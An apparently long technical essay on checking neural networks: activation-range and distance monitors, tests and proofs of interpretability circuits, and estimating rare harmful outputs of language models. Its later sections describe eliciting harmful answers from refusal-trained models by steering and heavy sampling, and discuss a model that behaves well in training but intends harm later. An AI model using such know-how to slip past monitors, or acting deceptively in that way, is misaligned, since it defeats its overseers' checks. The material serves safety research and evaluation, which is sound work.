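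The check needs just two comparisons per activation, and it never raises an alarm for an input used to build the boxes. New inputs are a different matter. If a layer has 4,096 independent activations and each leaves its range on 0.1% of ordinary inputs, the share of ordinary inputs that raise an alarm is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 98%.

Recording more inputs lowers the alarm rate slowly. A new value falls outside the range of N earlier ones with probability 2/(N + 1), so a rate of 0.1% for each value corresponds to about 2,000 recorded inputs. Reducing the alarm rate to 1% would require about 800,000 recorded inputs per class.

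Real activations are not independent, and when many of them leave their ranges on the same inputs, there are fewer alarms than independence would predict. In the tests on encrypted networks, the actual rates were 0% for new photographs and 5.18% for digits from another collection, counted over all the activations in the network. Developers can also widen the boxes until, say, 99% of new ordinary inputs pass. If they judge each input by its worst activation, as with the single score for many outputs, this controls the joint alarm rate without assuming independence.

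Wider boxes miss more unusual inputs, though, and even tight boxes don't account for how activations vary together. In the network with the narrow bump, the three neurons that form the bump have activations of 0.001, 0 and 0 at x = 0.8. Ordinary inputs produce similar values in each neuron, so all three activations fall inside their boxes and the check misses an error of 1.16. Only the combination is unusual, because the first activation minus twice the second plus the third is 0.001 here but always zero outside the bump.

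Dividing each class into clusters and giving each cluster its own box can exclude the gaps between clusters. If a class's activations gather near (0, 0) and (10, 10), a single box also accepts (0, 10), but two small boxes don't. Henzinger and his co-authors add clusters until a further one brings little improvement. Smaller boxes leave less room for ordinary variation, so they tend to cause more false alarms. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, propose a measure for choosing the cluster settings, and their monitors also use the activations of misclassified inputs. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) is a more recent example of work on boxes.

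Distance scores take the connections between activations into account. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation list a from the average μ of its class is

√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how the activations usually vary together. The formula measures each direction in units of its normal spread, so a deviation of 0.001 counts as large if that combination hardly ever varies. In principle, this would expose the bump. Rescaling a neuron changes neither this distance nor the verdict of a box, whereas it would change an ordinary Euclidean distance.

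Published detection rates are still modest. *MahaVar* (2026) compares such scores on images from unfamiliar classes, with thresholds set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images. The Mahalanobis distance missed 48% of the unfamiliar images on average. It missed 19% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and 76% on a set chosen to resemble the known classes. A simpler warning sign, the network's highest output probability, missed 65% on average.

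If 1,000 of every million inputs are unfamiliar, the distance score catches about 520 of them and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are genuine. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a slower automatic check, but not if a person has to look at each one.

An alarm based on a proved range is more informative. No input in the domain can trigger it if the computation is correct, so an alarm means that the input was outside the domain or that the computation went wrong. But proved ranges are often much wider than the values that occur, so many unusual inputs will stay inside them.

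## Checking a simplified account of the network's internals

Even a small language model computes thousands of activations for every word, too many for a person to follow. To understand a single behaviour, researchers therefore look for a circuit, a part of the network that they claim accounts for the behaviour by itself. A circuit may consist of neurons, image filters or connections between larger components. The claim amounts to a requirement that the circuit approximate the full network to within an allowed error.

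### Replacing the other activations

Testing a circuit requires a replacement value for every activation outside it. The simplest choice is zero. But if a neuron's activation is always close to 5, the later layers have adjusted to that constant during training, and setting it to zero disturbs the output for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Using the mean over many inputs avoids this problem, but the mean can also be a value that never occurs, such as 5 for a neuron whose activation is always either 0 or 10.

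Resampling runs the network on a second input and copies the activations from that run. Each copied value is one the network really produces, but the combination may still be impossible because the copied values come from one input and the circuit's own values from another.

Suppose someone claims that, in the network with the narrow bump at 0.8, the two neurons that compute |x| are the circuit and the three neurons that form the bump don't matter. Zero replacement leaves |x|, which differs from the network's output by only 0.0005 on average but by 1 at x = 0.8. Mean replacement adds the bump's average height, 0.0005, everywhere, so the error at the peak is still almost 1. Resampling adds the height of the bump at the second input, so the circuit and the network agree exactly unless one of the two inputs falls inside the bump. That happens for about 0.2% of pairs, so a test with 100 random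 pairs finds no disagreement about four times in five.

### Three published circuits

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is an early worst-case test of circuits. It tests three circuits published by other researchers, each for a narrow text-completion task. The indirect-object circuit should complete "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany". The greater-than circuit should complete "from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. Both are parts of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The docstring circuit, part of a smaller four-layer model, should name the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

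These circuits are sets of connections. For every connection outside the circuit, the test replaces the sending component's contribution on the actual input with its contribution on a replacement input. A component can therefore send its actual output to some later components and its output on the replacement input to others. For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 actual inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, giving a million pairs, and measured the KL divergence between the network's prediction and the circuit's.

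The original researchers used more similar pairs. For example, the replacement sentence for the indirect-object circuit had the same place and object, and only the names differed. The table gives results for both ways of pairing.

| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Largest, free pairing | Mean, original pairing | Largest, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
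| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the network is nearly certain of a name, a divergence of K means the circuit gives that name a probability of about e⁻ᴷ. A divergence of 14.64 corresponds to a probability of one in 2.3 million. With free pairing, the mean divergence of 5.15 corresponds to one in 170, so the indirect-object circuit fails even on average. The gap between average and worst case is clearer with the original pairing, where the mean of 0.59 corresponds to a probability of 55% and the maximum of 8.83 to about one in 7,000.

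Free pairing seems to me a fair test of the published explanation of the indirect-object circuit, although one could object that it is unfair to circuits that weren't designed for it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the explanation mentions only names, so a different place or object should make no difference. Even the original pairing produces severe failures.

Some of the failures follow a pattern. Six of the ten worst pairs for the indirect-object circuit involve a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that other parts of the network become active when the object is romantic. But the worst pair is the basketball example above, where the circuit's first choice is "them". For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs share one replacement input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit then predicts "file", although the actual function has no such parameter.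 The greater-than circuit does much better, and its first choice matches the network's even in its ten worst cases. These cases combine a late year such as 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, with a replacement year ending in 01, which leaves nearly every ending valid.

The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 inputs, so they estimate percentiles little better than 1,000 independent draws would. The test sentences also contain only eight different objects. The true worst case over all sentences of this form could be higher than 14.64.

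### Circuits with a proved tolerance

A verifier can check a circuit on every input in a region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

where f is the network, f_C is the circuit with fixed values in place of the other activations, and δ is the tolerance. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit at the input, so that both receive the same z and the joined network returns both outputs. α,β-CROWN then has to bound the difference between two outputs of a single network.

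The second guarantee covers resampling, which replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from another input. Here the joined network has two inputs, x and z. The full network runs on z, and the copy of the circuit runs on x but takes all activations outside the circuit from the run on z. The verifier must prove that, for every z in the region, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output on x.

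The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components from the last layers to the first, removing a component only if what remains still passes the check. Hadad and colleagues compared two versions of this search on four image networks. One checked that the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's stayed within the allowed error on three test images, and the other proved this for every image within a small distance of those three. Both versions replaced removed components' values with zero and compared only the score of the correct class or, for the runway network, its single output.

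| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuits | Size of verified circuits | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

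(The paper gives 31 neurons for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34, which also fits the percentages reported elsewhere in the paper.)

All the verified circuits were robust by construction, because the search never removes a component without a proof. The sampled search took less than a second per circuit, but it was a weak baseline because it checked only the three unaltered images. A search that also tried altered images would probably have done better. The result also depends on the requirement. When the circuit only had to preserve half of the correct digit's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits for digits were robust.

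The tolerance, δ, was not especially strict. It was 2 for digits and photographs, and a change of 2 in the correct class's score can multiply or divide its odds by 7.4 if the other scores stay the same.

In the test of replaced activations, between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zero replacement were robust, as were between 33% and 63% of those found with mean replacement. The verified circuits were again all robust, and took 176 to 5,409 seconds each. But for the photograph network, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so the circuits were not much simpler than the full network.

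The verified circuits also grow when the input region does. For digits, they averaged 15.8 of the 34 neurons with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, and 28.8 with changes of up to 0.05. For the runway network, doubling the permitted change from 0.005 to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. There may be no small part of these networks that reproduces the whole over a wide region. Some of the growth could also come from the verifier's limit of 45 seconds of branch and bound per check, because the search keeps every component whose removal it cannot prove harmless.

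These networks are tiny compared with language models. Judging by the layer sizes in the paper, the largest has about 270,000 parameters, less than 1/400 as many as GPT-2 small.

### Is the circuit as small as possible?

Removing components one at a time can miss a smaller circuit. If one component always adds 5 to the output and another always subtracts 5, removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both changes nothing.

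Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding a component never breaks a working circuit. They guarantee that property by checking inputs and replaced activations together, provided that any activations the network can produce separately can also occur together. This is a strong condition, and the running example violates it, because ReLU(x) can be 1 and ReLU(−x) can be 1, but no input produces both.

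Where the property holds, one can also tell how far a circuit is from the smallest possible one. A set of components is indispensable if removing the whole set breaks the full network. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each indispensable set, so the size of the smallest selection that does this is a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. If all the indispensable sets are known, that selection is itself the smallest circuit. In experiments on the digit network, the one-at-a-time search sometimes found a circuit whose size equaled the lower limit.

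### Turning an explanation into a proof

A circuit that passes these checks reproduces the network's output, but researchers usually also want to explain how. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test such an explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. For anything the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes the value that would reduce accuracy most. If the network would still answer a given input correctly, the omitted part doesn't matter for that input. Accuracy here is the share of all possible inputs that the network answers correctly, so the bound is on an average that covers every input.

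The experiment used 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Each network has a single attention head, which gives every number a weight and passes on a weighted mixture. In the trained networks, a number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time its value rises by 1, so the mixture consists mostly of the largest number. If that number is 40 and the other three are 30, it gets almost all the weight. If the other three are 39, it gets only 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, and small disturbances matter more.

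The order of the numbers also slightly affects the weights. Removing this effect left the networks' accuracy practically unchanged, so it would count as irrelevant in an ordinary replacement test. A proof still has to allow for the most harmful order.

The benefit of an explanation is a shorter proof. Running the network on all 17 million inputs gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, but this becomes impossible for larger networks. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its bound:

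| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also take the worst case over some combinations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention weights and the last number's direct effect | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof relies on a property of the architecture. If the network is right on every list that contains only the original list's largest number, its last number and at most one of the others, it is also right on the original list. Using this property makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the proven accuracy by a further 25 points.

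Taking each term's worst case separately loses precision, as it does in interval propagation. Suppose the output is the sum of 10y and −10y + z, where y lies between 0 and 1 and z between 0 and 0.1. The sum is z, so it is never negative. But the terms' separate minimums are 0 (at y = 0) and −10 (at y = 1), which add to −10. Averaging the second term over z gives −10y + 0.05, and moving this average into the first term fixes the problem. The first term is then 0.05 everywhere, what remains of the second is at least −0.05, and the bound is exactly 0. Without this rearrangement, the 70.2% in the table would be 34.9%.

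### Unexplained errors add up

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. The main pattern in this product, in which larger numbers get higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so approximating the product by the main pattern causes only a small error. Approximating each of the four matrices separately, without multiplying them out, would take less computation, but the proof would have to allow for the four small errors combining in the worst way. The resulting error limit is orders of magnitude above the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

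As with activation errors, most of these errors cancel in practice, but a proof can use this only if someone can explain why. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, and suggest that future work may have to settle for guarantees about the typical case.

### Two rival explanations

Compact proofs were useful in a disagreement over how small networks combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is one of the 120 ways to reorder them. Given two permutations, the network has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out both in turn. Two research groups had published different accounts of how networks do this. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues combined the two into a third account, and tried to turn it and one of the earlier accounts into proofs.

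The proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then computes the correct answer's lead in the idealised network and the most that the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must be right. The new explanation treats all permutations alike, so a single run of the idealised network establishes its lead for all 14,400 pairs.

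The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, in a third of the time it takes to run every input. For most of the others, the bound was 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where the explanation failed did not work the way it describes. Among the 55 networks without such deviations, the average bound was 91.7%. The earlier explanation, which concerns how neurons group permutations into families, gave 0% for every network.

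The evidence for that earlier explanation included replacement experiments. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still favored it. Passing a replacement test is therefore weak evidence for an explanation. A bound of 0% is weak evidence against one, since the explanation may be partly right or translating it into a proof may have loosened the bound. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because a wrong explanation cannot raise the bound above the true accuracy.

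### Larger models

So far, researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, because such proofs favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. They also say that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate the proofs. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that describes the activations in many layers with one short list of features, such as "a key object in the sentence". The proof tracks the error in this description from layer to layer. As with the activation errors earlier, each layer can enlarge the existing error and add a new one. Here, the new error arises because the features don't predict the next layer exactly.

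For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bounds are informative within a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model. A major source of new error is that several features act on the same neuron at once, while the proof tracks only the strongest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the total on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the activations, and to 80% with about 20% more description error. The formula for this part of the error covers only the layers of neurons. A proof for the whole model would also need formulas for attention and for the steps that rescale activations between layers.

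## Estimating rare failures when no bound can be proved

Nobody can yet prove a useful error bound for a large language model. Verifiers already struggle with transformers of about 70,000 parameters, and language models in wide use have billions. For these models, researchers ask a weaker question. Instead of trying to show that no allowed input fails, they estimate how probable a failure is:

p = probability that C(M(x)) = 1, for x drawn from D.

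Here M is the model and C is a detector that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. D is now a probability distribution, so it specifies how often each input occurs as well as which inputs are allowed. Failures are still possible even if p = 10⁻⁹.

By the rule of three, N random tests without a failure show only that the failure probability p is below 3/N. The methods in this section try to estimate much smaller probabilities from the same number of runs. Some treat the input as random and have the model always choose its top-scoring next token. Others fix the input and let the model pick each token at random, as chatbots usually do, so the same question can get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time.

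### The failure detector

Harm is hard to define formally, so researchers usually have a second model judge the outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. This event has an exact probability, but GPT-4 can be wrong, so that probability may differ from the probability that the code actually contains bugs.

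Suppose the judge misses a share m of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless outputs. The measured failure rate is then

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If the true failure rate is one in a million, and the judge misses 10% of failures and flags one harmless output in 10,000, the measured rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times too high. Researchers can measure such a low rate only if the judge's false alarm rate is much lower than one in a million, and confirming that would require people to label more than 3 million harmless outputs. Misses lower the measured rate. If the judge misses one kind of harm entirely, the estimate for that kind is zero, however many samples the researchers draw.

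The failure rate also depends on the cutoff used to define a failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, had a small model continue a children's story and scored each continuation for toxicity. About 4 continuations in 100,000 counted as toxic with a cutoff of 5, and about 29 in 100,000 with a cutoff of 3.

The Alignment Research Center wants a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe and that a useful model can almost always avoid triggering. It acknowledges in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that nobody knows how to build one. A model more capable than its judge might also produce harmful outputs that the judge accepts.

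### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. Write D(x) and q(x) for the probabilities of x under the two distributions. With N inputs drawn from q, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ [D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · C(M(xᵢ)).

If q makes an input 50 times as likely as D does, a failure on that input counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

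Suppose the network with the narrow bump at 0.8 receives inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and an error above 0.3 counts as a failure. Only 0.086% of inputs fail, so 1,000 random draws contain no failure about 42% of the time. A tester who suspects the region from 0.79 to 0.81 can draw half the inputs from there and half from the whole interval. Inputs in the suspected region then come up 50.5 times as often as before, and about 43 of the 1,000 draws fail. Dividing by 50.5 to correct for the extra sampling gives an estimated failure rate of 43/(50.5 × 1,000) = 0.00085, close to the true value of 0.00086.

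The method is much less useful if the tester suspects the wrong region. If half the draws come from the region between 0.4 and 0.6, where the ordinary error peaks, inputs in the bump come up half as often as before and each failure counts double. The estimate is still right on average, but it is zero about 65% of the time, and a single failure makes it 0.002, more than twice the true value. If all the draws come from that region, the estimate is always zero. An importance-sampling estimate of zero may therefore mean that failures are extremely rare or that the draws from q missed them.

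### Extrapolating from internal values

Activation extrapolation can estimate the failure rate without finding a failure. It runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to an internal value, and uses that distribution to calculate how often the value would cross the failure threshold.

Suppose the failure is that the model outputs a particular token. For each input, one records that token's score minus the best score among the others, and the failure occurs when this gap is positive. If the gap has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2, a failure requires a gap more than six standard deviations above the mean. The probability of this is about one in a billion for a normal distribution, but about one in 10,000 for a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, because its tails fall off more slowly. A thousand runs would probably contain no failure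 in either case, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

Wu and Hilton's better version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, takes the list of activations from each run just before the model computes its scores, rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated, and splits the list into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing the rest. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial lists, and the method counts how many would produce the token. The number of runs needed to estimate a failure probability p falls from about 1/p to about 1/√p when the two parts contribute equally to the failure, but does not fall when only one part matters. For p = 10⁻⁹, equal contributions reduce the number from a billion to about 32,000.

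The combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated values can still be dependent. In the running example, with x uniform between −1 and 1, x and |x| are uncorrelated even though x determines |x|.

### A comparison on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which nearly every token is independent of the others. For each distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens, each of which the model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured these rates by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, and allowed each estimation method about 65,536 runs.

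One importance-sampling method adjusts the token probabilities at each input position separately, favouring tokens that gradients suggest will raise the target's score. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The table shows the typical factor by which an estimate was off, calculated from the squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

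| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, positions separate | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Normal curve fitted to the score gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Importance sampling had the lowest error at every model size, but a typical error of a factor of five is still large. The comparison also gave every method information it would not have in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, which a logarithmic measure cannot score, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which the methods are meant to estimate.

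In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test with an error measure that accepts estimates of zero and needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities. They added a third method, which divides a rare event into stages. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each easy to estimate. At each stage, their program keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them, and raises the threshold for the next stage.

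When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat all the others on the one- and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. That bias may be welcome in a safety audit, but it isn't a bound, because the next estimate could still be too low. The staged method badly underestimated the probability of some tokens because it draws activations from a fitted distribution whose tails don't match the real ones.

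### Harmful answers from larger models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, held each question fixed and studied the models' random answers to it. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

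To estimate these probabilities from fewer answers, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model. They averaged the activations for harmful and for harmless examples, took the difference, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. The steered model complies much more often, and importance sampling corrects for that. If the steered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. Steering too hard produces answers that the original would hardly ever write, which are of little use for estimating its behavior. They therefore mix the two models' predictions, switch back to the original model after some number of tokens, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings.

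The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating probabilities near 10⁻⁴ took only 500 samples. However, the estimates from 10,000 answers are themselves imprecise for probabilities that small. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the true probability.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimate, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Another model reworded the question in 25 ways without trying to make it more harmful, and the worst version had an estimate of 0.28, about two million times higher. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers quickly.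 The lowest estimates are harder to trust, because a steered model that misses the most likely harmful answers also gives a very low estimate.

Liu and colleagues avoid the unsafe model. Their method samples from the original model and, at intervals, copies the unfinished texts that seem likely to fail and drops some of the others. Suppose there are 100 texts, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look as if they might turn toxic. The method could replace these two with 50 copies of them that share their total weight of 0.02, and keep 50 of the other 98 to share the remaining 0.98. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the finished texts that failed. Because each group's total weight stays the same, bad guesses about which texts will fail make the estimate vary more between runs, but it is still right on average.

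With 1,024 answers per run on Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimate was off by 14% to 26% in three categories of harmful request. Angell and colleagues' method, as Liu and colleagues ran it, was off by 31% to 129%. On one children's story with a toxicity rate of about one in 80,000, the best version was off by 1%. But that is the error in the average of 40 runs, and the spread between runs was larger than the average. The reference rate is also uncertain by roughly a quarter, because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million.

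The newer method also stays more accurate when the definition of failure changes. For the story with the movable cutoff, both methods first sampled for a cutoff of 5. When Liu and colleagues reused those samples for a cutoff of 3, the steering method's error rose from 3% to 58%, because it had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones. For most versions of the newer method, the error stayed within about 2%.

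### Forecasting from a small test

A company that has tested a thousand questions may want to know how bad the worst of the next hundred thousand will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test question elicits the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities. The forecast assumes that −ln(probability) for the worst question shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

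For example, suppose the worst question in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The values of −ln(probability) are 13.8 and 9.2, so the second is two thirds of the first. If the value falls to two thirds again with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, it will be 6.1 for the worst in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that CLEVER also uses to estimate Lipschitz constants.

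Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run to compute. From 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000:

| | Their method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst question | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
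| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, chance of any harmful output (from 1,000 questions) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

The baseline fits one curve to all the test questions instead of concentrating on the worst ten. Forecasts were more accurate with larger tests. With 900 test questions and a target of 90,000 questions, 86% of the new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted three times in four whether any question would succeed more than half the time.

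The chance of at least one harmful output across many questions can be high even if each question is very unlikely to elicit one. If each of 100,000 questions independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful output, the chance that at least one does so is 63%.

These forecasts went up to 500,000 questions, while real deployments handle billions. Extending them that far can fail if the test lacks some rare kind of question, just as a CLEVER estimate can fail if it misses a bump. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates predicted the worst case among unseen questions well. But this was an easy test, because they randomly split rewordings of the same 309 requests between the test set and the unseen set, so most of the unseen questions closely resembled questions in the test set.

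### Estimating from the weights

All the methods so far run the model on some inputs. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate failure probabilities from the weights instead, because some failures are too rare to find by any search. In work done there, Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that leads to a given hash, so importance sampling gives an estimate of zero. But anyone who recognises the calculation as a hash can estimate the probability by treating the output as random.

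The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together. If each holds on one input in a million and the three are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three rates separately takes about 3 million samples instead of 10¹⁸. But if the conditions are not independent and the same inputs trigger all three, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

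The programme rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, every network has an explanation of its structure, at most about as long as its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. With 1/ε² random samples, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output, and the algorithm has to match that for every ε. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure and doesn't assume that the inputs it has checked represent the rest. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

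An explanation could satisfy the principle trivially by containing the answer. To rule this out, the network takes a second input, the context, and the estimates must be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts. A stronger version of the principle requires that finding the explanation take at most a constant factor longer than training the network. Unlike the circuit explanations in the previous section, these explanations don't have to make sense to a person, because only the algorithm uses them.

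An algorithm that only matched sampling would be only a small advance. Researchers hope that an algorithm that never does worse than sampling will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

### Cumulant propagation

The Center's main tool describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants, numbers that capture the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from normality. Without running the network, the method starts from the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, using an approximate formula for the ReLUs, until it reaches the output.

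In the running example, let x follow a standard normal distribution. The activations ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is −0.159. The output |x| therefore has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.159 = 0.363, both exact apart from rounding. A normal distribution with this mean and variance exceeds 3 with probability 0.00013, but the true probability is 0.0027, about 20 times higher, so estimating the tail accurately requires higher-order cumulants.

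Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) worked out how to track cumulants efficiently in networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each additional order of cumulants divides the mean squared error by roughly the network's width (the number of neurons per layer). They proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the calculation is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used ReLUs.

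For networks of width 256, the method's best versions needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when there were four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Computation here is measured in arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling because its code was not optimised for the hardware.

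The new method had its biggest advantage on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value inside a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold, using as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, random sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The new method had an error below 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around 2 in a million, and was more accurate than every alternative they tried down to about 2 in 100 million.

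In trained networks, the method can miss a few particular high-order cumulants that training has made important, because it tracks only the lowest orders. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes adding "advice" that identifies which cumulants to track. Another algorithm would update the advice at every training step, but that algorithm doesn't exist yet. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees stop applying as soon as training changes the random weights. On the small trained transformers described earlier, the Center's attempt to reason from activations, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, performed worse than importance sampling.

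### Wrong estimates and the wrong distribution

Unlike a proved bound, every estimate in this section can be too low without any sign of it in the result. Researchers can check the methods on failures that are common enough to count, but the methods matter most when failures are too rare to count.

The Alignment Research Center replies that rough estimates may be enough for the case it worries about most, a model that behaves well in training but intends to cause harm later. Such a model will occasionally mistake a test for the real world, while a harmless model would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are so complex. The two models' failure probabilities should therefore differ by many orders of magnitude, and an estimate that is off by a factor of a thousand could still distinguish them. This is a reasonable answer to imprecision, but it doesn't help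 if the estimator doesn't account for the mechanism behind the failures at all and returns nearly zero for both models. Importance sampling and low-order cumulants tend to fail this way.

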